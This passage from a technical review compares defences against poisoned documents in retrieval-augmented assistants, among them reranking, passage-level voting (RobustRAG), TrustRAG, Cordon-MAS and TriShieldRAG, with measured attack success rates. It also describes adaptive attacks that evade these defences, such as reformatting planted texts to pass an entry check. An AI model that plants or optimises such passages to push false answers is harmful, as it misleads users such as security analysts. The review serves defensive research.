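| Three-part check by Munir and colleagues | A second embedding model and a language model | By copying the question, or with full access to the retriever |
| RevPRAG | The generator's activations and labelled examples | With full access to the retriever but none to the generator |
| RAGForensics | A reported question and its wrong answer, and a language model | By copying the question, or with full access to the retriever |

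RevPRAG comes closest to testing transfer between generators, because its attacker had no access to the generator that produced the answers. The attacker could still inspect the target's retriever.

The choice of surrogate retriever affects detection indirectly, because text that transfers well to other retrievers tends to be hard to filter. The perplexity filter caught nearly all of the garbled passages by Zhong and colleagues, which almost never worked on another retriever. It caught few of *SilentRetrieval*'s readable texts, which often worked on other retrievers. A perplexity filter therefore mostly removes text that would have failed anyway when the attacker does not know the retriever. PoisonedRAG's copied questions are an exception, since they rank well on many retrievers and can still have high perplexity.

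*TriShieldRAG* (2026) argues for separate checks when a document enters the store, when the system retrieves it and when the generator answers, because an attacker can tune a text to pass any single check. The checks are worth combining only if they look for different things, as a signature check and an activation detector largely do. Perplexity filters at entry and retrieval would both miss the same fluent text.

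## Limiting the effect of poisoned text that is retrieved

Filters miss most fluent poisoned text, so some defences are meant to limit its effect once it is in the store, either by lowering its rank in the search results or by stopping a few bad passages from deciding the answer. *SilentRetrieval* tested both approaches against its own attack. Together they cut the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 57.5% to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long.

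### Ranking the results with a second model

A reranker scores text differently from the retriever, so a passage that ranks highly only because of the retriever's errors should drop, while a relevant one should stay near the top.

Combined retrieval adds word matching for the same reason. In a simple version, the system gives each passage $d$ a weighted sum of two scores for the question $q$:

$$s(q,d) = w\,s_{\text{words}}(q,d) + (1-w)\,s_{\text{embedding}}(q,d)$$

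Suppose the combined score is the average of a passage's embedding score and its shared-word score, each from 0 to 1. A planted passage that scores 0.9 on embeddings but only 0.2 on shared words gets 0.55. A genuine passage with 0.7 and 0.6 gets 0.65 and ranks higher. A planted passage that copies the question would score well on both, so combined retrieval probably does little against PoisonedRAG. Mu and colleagues describe combined retrieval as the mainstream design, so many assistants already have whatever protection it gives.

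The next table shows what *SilentRetrieval* measured with one poisoned text per question.

| How the system ranks passages | Top-5 hit rate | Top-10 hit rate | Answers endorsing the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Embeddings and words | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Embeddings, then a reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Embeddings and words, then a reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

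The reranker was small and added about 120 milliseconds per question. A reranker with ten times as many parameters lowered the top-ten hit rate further, from 73.2% to 68.4%, and added 340 milliseconds.

The generator reads the top five passages, and dividing the last column by the top-five hit rate gives 75% to 77% in every row. Reranking and combined retrieval kept some poisoned texts from reaching the generator but did not weaken those that did.

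The gains were probably modest because these texts are readable and on topic, so a second model also scores them as relevant. The gains are larger against text fitted more narrowly to embeddings. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), such text had a retrieval rate of 38% with a dense retriever and 0% with combined retrieval. The paper's summary says text optimised for both embeddings and word matching succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, but the paper also gives a figure of 100%. In *RAGuard* (2026), word matching alone resisted nearly all the test texts, but its designers had aimed those texts at dense retrievers and expect a real attacker to target both kinds of retriever.

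Attacks designed with knowledge of the reranker regained part of their effect. In *SilentRetrieval*, the top-ten hit rate rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, and from 67.3% to 71.6% when the system also used combined retrieval. The attacker had a reranker of the same type as the defender's, so the test did not measure how well the attack would work against an unknown one.

Munir and colleagues use disagreement between embedding models more directly. Their system embeds the retrieved passages again with a model of a different design, groups them by similarity, and drops those outside the largest group. If no group has a clear majority, it keeps all the passages. The second model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the three that Hu and colleagues used to design their poisoned text, so text from that attack might appear normal under both models. The check could also drop genuine passages if they are not in the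 majority.

### Reading passages separately

When retrieved passages share a prompt, a persuasive passage can affect how the model treats the others. Under passage isolation, the model answers from each passage in a separate prompt, and software counts the answers. Each poisoned passage then adds only one answer to the count, however persuasive it is.

Suppose an analyst asks whether a newly reported flaw affects the company's web server. The system retrieves five passages, one of them planted. The table compares a flaw that several sources have covered with one that only the vendor has described.

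| Passage | Answer for a well-covered flaw | Answer for a new flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's advisory | Affected | Affected |
| Analyst's report | Affected | Cannot tell |
| Security blog | Affected | Cannot tell |
| Server manual | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Planted page | Not affected | Not affected |

The true answer wins by three votes to one for the well-covered flaw, but the vote is tied at one each for the new flaw. If a second planted page displaced the server manual, the false answer would win by two votes to one.

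Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed this idea into RobustRAG, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For a simple vote, the guarantee holds when

$$n_1 - n_2 > m$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the genuine passages that remain, and $m$ is the number of poisoned passages. An attacker can add at most $m$ votes to the runner-up, which is too few to catch the leader. In the example, the well-covered flaw meets the condition because 3 − 0 is greater than 1. The new flaw does not, because 1 − 0 only equals 1.

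Most answers are harder to count than a choice between "affected" and "not affected", so RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the retrieved passages. For longer answers, another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word when it reads each passage separately.

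On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when nobody had tampered with the passages, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee that RobustRAG would answer 38% of questions correctly whatever the attacker wrote, while the ordinary system had no guarantee for any question. Their tests mainly allowed one poisoned passage among ten. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

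The guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything about the system, so the choice of surrogate does not matter. Its weak point is the limit on the number of poisoned passages. As *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) points out, a few additions to a large store can still be the majority of what the system retrieves. Operators of a live system also cannot check the condition, because they do not know which passages are genuine. Xiang and colleagues calculated the 38% from clean test data.

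*SilentRetrieval* tested a simpler form of isolation, with a majority vote. The share of answers endorsing the false claim fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten. The 38.2% figure is surprisingly high, given that each question had only one poisoned text and therefore one false vote. That vote probably won when the genuine passages gave no answer or several different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that most searches on similar questions returned only one correct text in the top five, which supports this explanation.

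Isolation and the retrieval defences appear to work largely independently. With isolation, about half of the poisoned texts that reached the generator changed the answer, compared with three quarters without it. With reranking and combined retrieval, a poisoned text still reached the generator for 54.7% of questions. If half of those texts changed the answer, the attack would succeed on about 27% of questions, close to the measured 25.6%.

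With ten passages and all the defences, the rate fell to 21.3%, and the delay rose to eleven times the original. The rate was also 21.3% when the judge model scored texts that contained no false claim, so little of the attack's effect may have remained. But *SilentRetrieval* measured that baseline without defences, and it might be lower with them.

Isolation cannot help the device-security assistant, which retrieves only one description of each attack.

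### Looking for passages that agree too closely

Voting fails when poisoned passages outnumber genuine ones. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect poisoned passages by their similarity to each other, since those written for the same question by the same method tend to have similar embeddings. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and removes a group whose embeddings are unusually close together. A check on shared wording is meant to protect genuine passages when there is only one poisoned text.

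The language model then generates text about the question from its training, compares this text with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. The next table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

| Defence | 1 of 5 passages poisoned | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
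| None | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| TrustRAG, grouping only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| TrustRAG, complete | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Grouping worked well against two or more poisoned passages, and the comparison with the model's knowledge handled most cases with only one. Even with all five passages poisoned, TrustRAG answered 83% of questions correctly. Those answers must have come from the model's memory, since there were no genuine passages to draw on.

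The model's existing knowledge is of little use for a newly disclosed flaw, and the model may even reject a true advisory because it contradicts that knowledge.

Two defences from October 2026, *GuardRAG* (2026) and CoordGuard (from *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*), also look for tight groups. Genuine sources can look similar too, for example when several websites repeat a vendor's notice. Munir and colleagues instead assume that the largest group is genuine, so they keep it and drop the outliers. Their approach is better suited to defending against a single poisoned text than against many, where removing a tight group works better, and a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect.

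TrustRAG is also less effective against newer attacks. In *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack with disguised documents succeeded 20.9% to 29.1% of the time against TrustRAG, depending on the retriever. It succeeded 34.9% to 53.1% of the time against RobustRAG and about 60% against a reranker.

### Keeping retrieved text away from the model that answers

A model can detect that passages contradict each other and still follow the false one. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions, and the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. Their defense instead keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer.

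Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents, which are language-model programs with different permissions:

- The extractor reads the passages and reduces them to short factual claims.
- The auditor compares the claims without seeing the passages.
- The gate decides whether the claims that pass the audit are enough to answer the question.
- The synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

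Persuasive wording in a poisoned passage never reaches the synthesiser, although a false claim still can. To catch such claims, the auditor calculates a risk score for each claim $c$:

$$R(c) = I(c) \times \big(1 - S(c)\big)$$

Here $I(c)$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and $S(c)$ is the share of other documents' claims on the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65. A false claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half of the related claims agreed with it, it would score 0.45 and pass.

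The auditor could reject a vendor's first notice about a new flaw even though it is true. Like the unsupported false claim, the notice has a large influence on the answer, and no other document supports it yet.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on about 50 questions from each of five collections. It lowered the average attack success rate, counting answers that endorsed the false claim, from 27.5% to 2.1%. The rate was 14.3% with RobustRAG and 26.0% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's poor result conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' tests and may not be a fair comparison, because Yu and colleagues describe TrustRAG as scoring consensus between sources, which is not how Zhou and colleagues' system works.

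The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Much of it came from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, where the rate fell from 62% to 2%. When Yu and colleagues drew a different sample of SciFact questions, the rate with Cordon-MAS was 26.5%.

Cordon-MAS is weakest against several poisoned texts that support each other. When the researchers attacked it this way, knowing how the auditor worked, 63.3% of attempts got past every check. They recommend adding evidence from outside the retrieved passages, such as source records or a verified knowledge base.

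### Layers with a shared blind spot

Combining defences helps only if they fail for different reasons. *TriShieldRAG* adds two layers after its check at entry. The second layer reranks passages by a trust score, which depends on their source, agreement with other passages, and relevance. In the third, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 read the remaining passages and vote. If they disagree too much, the system drops the least trusted passages, searches again and holds one more vote.

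The researchers tested it with five of PoisonedRAG's published texts per question. They then repeated the test with an adaptive attack that changed the texts' formatting but not their false claims.

| Questions | Poisoned texts | Attack success without defences | Attack success with all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | As published | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Reformatted | 56% | 62% |
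| HotpotQA | As published | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Reformatted | 86% | 85% |

The entry check had provided almost all the protection on Natural Questions, and it relied on a single formatting feature of the published texts. Without that feature, all 500 poisoned texts passed the check. The other two layers then gave no protection, and on Natural Questions they made the results slightly worse.

Both of those layers depend on the retrieved passages as a group. Poisoned texts written for one question share a lot of vocabulary, so they get higher agreement scores. On Natural Questions, they began to rank above genuine passages when they made up 21% of the results, whereas the researchers had expected this to happen at 50%. When the models disagreed, the system could then discard a genuine passage as the least trusted and hold the second vote on the remaining passages.

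Using models from three companies did not make their votes independent, because they all read the same passages. In a separate test, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five passages was a reformatted text, 42% when two were and 99% when all five were. The models agreed slightly more when every passage was poisoned (0.96) than when none was (0.94). RobustRAG's votes are more independent, even with one model, because each vote is based on different passages.

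These results came even though the researchers had labelled the planted texts as untrusted in their source records, which lowered those texts' trust scores. A real system would lack this advantage because an attacker would try to publish under an ordinary label.

### Which defences faced transferred text

*SilentRetrieval* tested reranking, combined retrieval and voting only with Contriever, the retriever it had used to design the poisoned texts. It tested transfer to five other retrievers without any defences. The two sets of results cannot simply be multiplied to estimate how well the defences would work against transferred text. Changing the retriever and adding a reranker both remove text that depends on Contriever's errors, so poisoned text that a different retriever still returns may be more likely than average to get past a reranker too.

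The TrustRAG tests do not fill this gap, because Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the knowledge base, the retriever and the weights of open models. Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who could not inspect the target and whose poisoned texts followed Hu and colleagues' method. But the target used Contriever, one of the three embedding models that Hu and colleagues had used to design their texts, so this was not a clear test on an unseen retriever.

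*TriShieldRAG* comes closest to testing transferred text. PoisonedRAG's released texts had been tested with Contriever and PaLM 2, and *TriShieldRAG* used them against a different retriever and three other language models. However, the texts came from PoisonedRAG's black-box version, which does not optimise text on a surrogate retriever. The test therefore shows that relevant false text can defeat layered defences on a new system, but not how those defences would handle text optimised on a surrogate.

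### Accuracy, delay and fresh information

A defence that discards evidence can also make answers worse when no text is poisoned. On Natural Questions without poisoning, Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 45%, while TrustRAG raised it to 84%. Xiang and colleagues saw no such loss on RealtimeQA, so the loss in accuracy from reading passages separately seems to depend on the questions and the model. *TriShieldRAG*'s last layer discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack.

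Cordon-MAS refused to answer 40% of clean questions. It was right on 78% to 86% of those it answered, so about 49% of all questions received a correct answer, compared with about 53% for the ordinary system. The ordinary system answered the other 47% wrongly, with no sign that those answers were wrong. For a security team, a refusal is usually safer than a false "not affected", but an analyst then has to deal with each refused question.

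In Zhou and colleagues' timings, TrustRAG took about twice as long as an ordinary system, and RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long. Cordon-MAS took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. RobustRAG can read passages in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. A team with thousands of alerts a day could save money by using it only for answers that would close an alert or leave a flaw unpatched.

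New information is harder to protect because voting and cross-checking favour claims that several sources repeat, and TrustRAG's fallback favours what the model learned in training. The first accurate notice of a new flaw may appear in only one source and be missing from the training data. Giving more weight to the vendor's advisory would help if the system can verify where it came from.

Another option is to search for more evidence when the retrieved passages conflict. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) identifies an unresolved fact on which the answer depends and searches for a record that would settle it. On 48 test cases, it improved what the paper calls safe accuracy by 14.6 points over the comparison method, doing better in eight cases and worse in one. The tests assume that the searchable collection contains an independent record, which may not be true just after a flaw becomes public.
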